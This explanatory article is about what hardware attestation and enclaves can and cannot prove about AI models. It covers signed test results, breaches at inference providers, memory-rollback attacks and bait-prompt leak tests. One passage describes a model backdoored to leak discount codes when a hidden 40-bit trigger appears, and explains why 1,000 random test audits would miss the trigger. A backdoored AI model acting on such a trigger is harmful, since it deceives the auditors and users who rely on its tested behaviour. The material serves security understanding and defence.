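Attestation can also link a test result to a particular model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes research on "property cards", records that an enclave signs so that nobody else can forge them. Laminator, by Duddu and colleagues, applies this approach to a model's performance, and Attestable Audits, by Schnabl and colleagues, applies it to safety measurements. Enclaves need far less computing for this than zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a fact mathematically without revealing the data behind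 it.

The freight company could use the idea to test whether a model leaks codes:

1. An enclave loads the model and a test program, and records a hash of each.
2. The model audits 1,000 dummy programs, each containing a fake discount code.
3. The test program counts how many audit reports contain a code.
4. The processor signs the count together with the hashes.
5. Before the real audit, the company checks that the new enclave has loaded weights with the same hash.

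If no code appears in 1,000 reports, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that the model leaks in fewer than 0.3 per cent of similar audits. This estimate applies only to similar audits because a change in the model's instructions could change the result. The signed record should therefore include the instructions and settings as well as the weights.

The test could miss a deliberately hidden fault. Suppose someone had trained the model to leak codes only when a program contained one particular 40-bit value. The chance that 1,000 randomly written dummy programs would include that value is about one in 1.1 billion. The record would be genuine and the score correct, but the trainer could still make the model leak codes by putting the value in a program.

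### What a hash can't describe

A hash identifies a file without describing what the file does. Changing one number in a model's weights gives a completely different hash, even if the model's answers stay the same. A matching hash shows that two files are identical, so the company can learn about the model's behaviour from the match only if it already knows something about how one of the files behaves.

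Attestation can't show what a model infers. Two copies of the same model might receive the same 160 freight quotes with different instructions. One might use the quotes to work out the company's tariff formula, while the other chose the cheapest shipment. Hashing the instructions would distinguish the two copies, but it wouldn't reveal what either had concluded. The weights don't contain a list of inferences that an auditor could read, either.

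Attestation can confirm that the agreed output filter is running, but not that the filter's byte limit is low enough to protect the company's secrets. The Agentic AI Foundation makes the same point about the software that runs a model, which can pass attestation and still export the weights if the approved version includes a function for doing so.

Attestation of an enclave reveals nothing about what happens to an output after it leaves. A buyer can give an audit report to another model and ask it to write a competing program. The company could require that the report go only to a second attested enclave, but if a person reads it, hardware can't control what that person does with it.

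### Changes after the measurement

Birkholz and colleagues point out that an attester's state may change immediately after it produces its evidence. A fresh nonce shows that the processor signed the report recently, but the measurement in the report may describe software that the enclave loaded weeks ago.

In November 2026, for example, an attacker ran malicious code on the servers of NEAR AI, which sells access to AI models running in enclaves. The servers used SGLang, an open-source program for running models. As Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, SGLang's function for updating weights can run incoming data as code. Operators should protect this function with a password, but NEAR AI had not set one. The attacker reached SGLang's administrative functions through a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy.

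According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have observed requests on the affected server, including those in confidential mode. A startup measurement would not have revealed the attack, because the attacker exploited approved code instead of replacing it.

Publishing the code behind a measurement lets outsiders look for faults, but it doesn't ensure that they will find them. A company called teemoon nearly caught the problem when it examined dozens of NEAR AI's software images. It noted as early as August that the control functions had no password, but missed both the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy.

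A measurement also can't list in advance the scripts that an AI agent writes while it works. TDX's additional registers can record code loaded later, but only if the software that loads it makes the entry. The freight company would do better to approve and attest a sandbox that confines whatever the agent writes.

### Checking code that must stay secret

A measurement is useful only to someone who knows which code it identifies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the operator of an agent with secret code can prove the code ran unaltered. Attestation alone can't convince anyone that the code has a particular property, such as being free of back doors.

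The freight company's customers face this problem too. A customer who runs the program on its own server may want to know that the program doesn't send shipment data to the company's other clients, but the company doesn't want to publish the source code.

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes using two enclaves. One compiles the source code and signs a certificate linking the source's hash to the measurement of the compiled program. The other runs automated checks on the same source and signs a certificate linking its hash to the results. The customer confirms that both certificates contain the same source hash and that the running program has the certified measurement. The customer then knows that the program came from source code that passed the checks, without seeing either the source or the compiled program.

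Imamura built a prototype on Intel SGX that ran Bandit, which checks Python code for common security mistakes. A clean result from such a tool means only that it found none of the problems it checks for, so the result doesn't show the customer whether the freight program treats every client fairly.

An AI auditor can answer broader questions. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes one for vendors that need an outside assessment but don't want to show auditors their trade secrets. The AI auditor's answers could reveal those secrets, however, so the vendor would still have to limit the answers. The paper also warns that someone who measures how long a model takes to produce each token might infer what the model is processing.

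Publishing the source's hash is usually safe, but someone who already had the whole source except the 40-bit discount code could try every code until the hash matched. The company can prevent this by including a long random value in the source.

### Who checks the evidence

The freight company can run its own verifier, but it still depends on the chip maker, AMD. AMD's root key ultimately certifies the keys that sign attestation reports, and AMD designed the hardware that takes the measurements. If AMD makes a mistake or acts dishonestly, the freight company cannot tell from a report. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes this arrangement as separating who runs a chip from who secures it.

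In rented clouds, that separation is often incomplete. Eisoldt and colleagues found that all the major cloud providers keep control of critical parts of the software that customers have to trust. Some also intervene in the attestation process, so the provider may be judging whether an enclave is sound even though the enclave is meant to keep that provider out.

Many providers also offer a virtual TPM, which is software that imitates a security chip and stores measurements and keys. It typically keeps its permanent data in a file on the host. Encrypting the file may hide its contents, but doesn't necessarily stop the host from altering it or restoring an older copy.

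Some customers use enclaves specifically to deny the provider access. Germany's health technology body, gematik, requires enclaves for electronic patient records, among other uses, and operators must be technically unable to reach the encryption keys. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party can first ask a verifier to attest the verifier's own software. This helps if an intruder might have altered the verifier, but the relying party still needs an initial reason to trust the verifier's hardware.

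Common formats could make independent checking easier. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation took over TRACE, an open standard that AMD, Intel, Microsoft and others had developed for evidence about AI agents as they run (Kovacs, 2026, *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*). With a standard format, checkers would still rely on chip makers' keys to authenticate the hardware.

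Privacy advocates doubt that enclaves give enough protection when a powerful company runs the whole service. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, give the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They contrast enclaves with end-to-end encryption, which helps guarantee mathematically that a messaging company can't read messages. They worry less about AI features that run entirely on a user's phone than about those that need a company's server.

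*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a blog post accompanying an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially against a company as powerful as Meta, and recommends keeping any AI on the user's own device. The freight company can't follow that advice if it wants to sell the program to customers who insist on running it themselves.

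### Stolen signing keys and tampered memory

Attestation fails completely if an attacker obtains a signing key. Birkholz and colleagues warn that such an attacker can forge evidence, and Pogorelec notes that you can't tell from a valid signature that someone has stolen the key.

A customer who extracted the key from a server's processor could use it to forge a report containing the freight loader's correct measurement, the company's nonce and the customer's own public key. The report would pass every check, so the company would send the decryption key, and the customer could read the program on an ordinary computer. Cancelling permission afterwards wouldn't help, because the customer would already have a readable copy.

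The company can limit the damage from a stolen key by accepting reports only from particular chips, such as those in a data centre it trusts. A key stolen from any other server would then be useless. Birkholz and colleagues recommend this kind of restriction because physical possession of a device makes many attacks possible. AMD's chip-specific keys allow it, but cloud providers can also use an AMD key that identifies the provider instead of the chip. The restriction does little on a customer-held machine, since the company has to accept reports from the customer's own chip.

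Recent physical attacks on enclaves include TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM, all from 2025, and DDRop, from September 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop affects Intel's TDX and the server version of SGX, as well as AMD's SEV-SNP. DDRop lets an attacker feed old encrypted data back to the enclave. The attacker must control the server and have an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its DDR5 memory.

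A customer could try to use this method to restore an earlier count of quotes in the freight program's memory. Unlike an ordinary rollback, this wouldn't require restarting the enclave.

DDRop is close to the physical attacks that the Confidential Computing Consortium says enclaves should resist. The owner of a valuable program should therefore not treat attestation from a customer's own machine as proof that the program is safe there.

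### What attestation adds to a promise

An owner who lets a hosted AI model read the freight program sends the company's source code in a prompt. Many inference providers, the companies that run models, offer "zero data retention", a promise not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. In 2026 the security company Dragos tested how well providers kept prompts private.

Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that Dragos planted bait in about two million prompts. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake credentials, including keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use the credentials, so any login attempt showed that someone had read the prompt containing them.

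The tests, from July to November, found intruders at three or more providers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that none of the three knew until Dragos told them, and that the earliest break-in dated from mid-July. Intermediaries had also read prompts or passed them to companies that should not have received them, even when the requests were marked for zero data retention.

OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, removed three of them and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Each endpoint gives access to one model at one provider. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it would adapt Dragos's method for ongoing tests.

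According to Kang, the AI developer MiniMax acknowledged that its security system had saved and later opened links from prompts, including some from zero-retention requests. Kang also describes a disclosure by the software company Notion that one of its suppliers, Fireworks AI, had kept data despite a contract that forbade it.

Attestation could have addressed much of this. If a customer encrypts a prompt so that only an attested enclave can read it, intermediaries and intruders on the host see only ciphertext. Outsiders who review the attested software might notice a security tool that saves links. The customer can also check the evidence before sending anything, whereas Dragos could detect a leak only after someone took the bait.

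But the provider has to use the enclave properly. One of the removed providers was apparently Phala, which sells only enclave-based services. Miller reports that the breached server was running in a bypass mode intended for developers, and that the attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. Miller thinks proper use of the enclave should have stopped the attack. A customer's software should therefore refuse to send a prompt when attestation is missing or shows a bypass mode.

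Encryption can also fail when it leaves part of a request unprotected. Venice, which resells access to models in enclaves, used a format that left the key for encrypting the answer outside the encrypted part of the request. An insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the code since March, including one by Miller, had not found this flaw.

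The strongest models are also not widely available with attestation. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that, as of September 2026, neither Amazon's Bedrock nor Google's Vertex AI offered attested use of models through its API, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document such a service. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing one.

The freight company could combine attestation with Dragos's method by putting a fake discount code in the copy of the program that a model reads. If anyone entered that code, the company would know the copy had leaked. A competitor who wanted only the routing method would have no reason to try the code, so the company might never find out about the leak.
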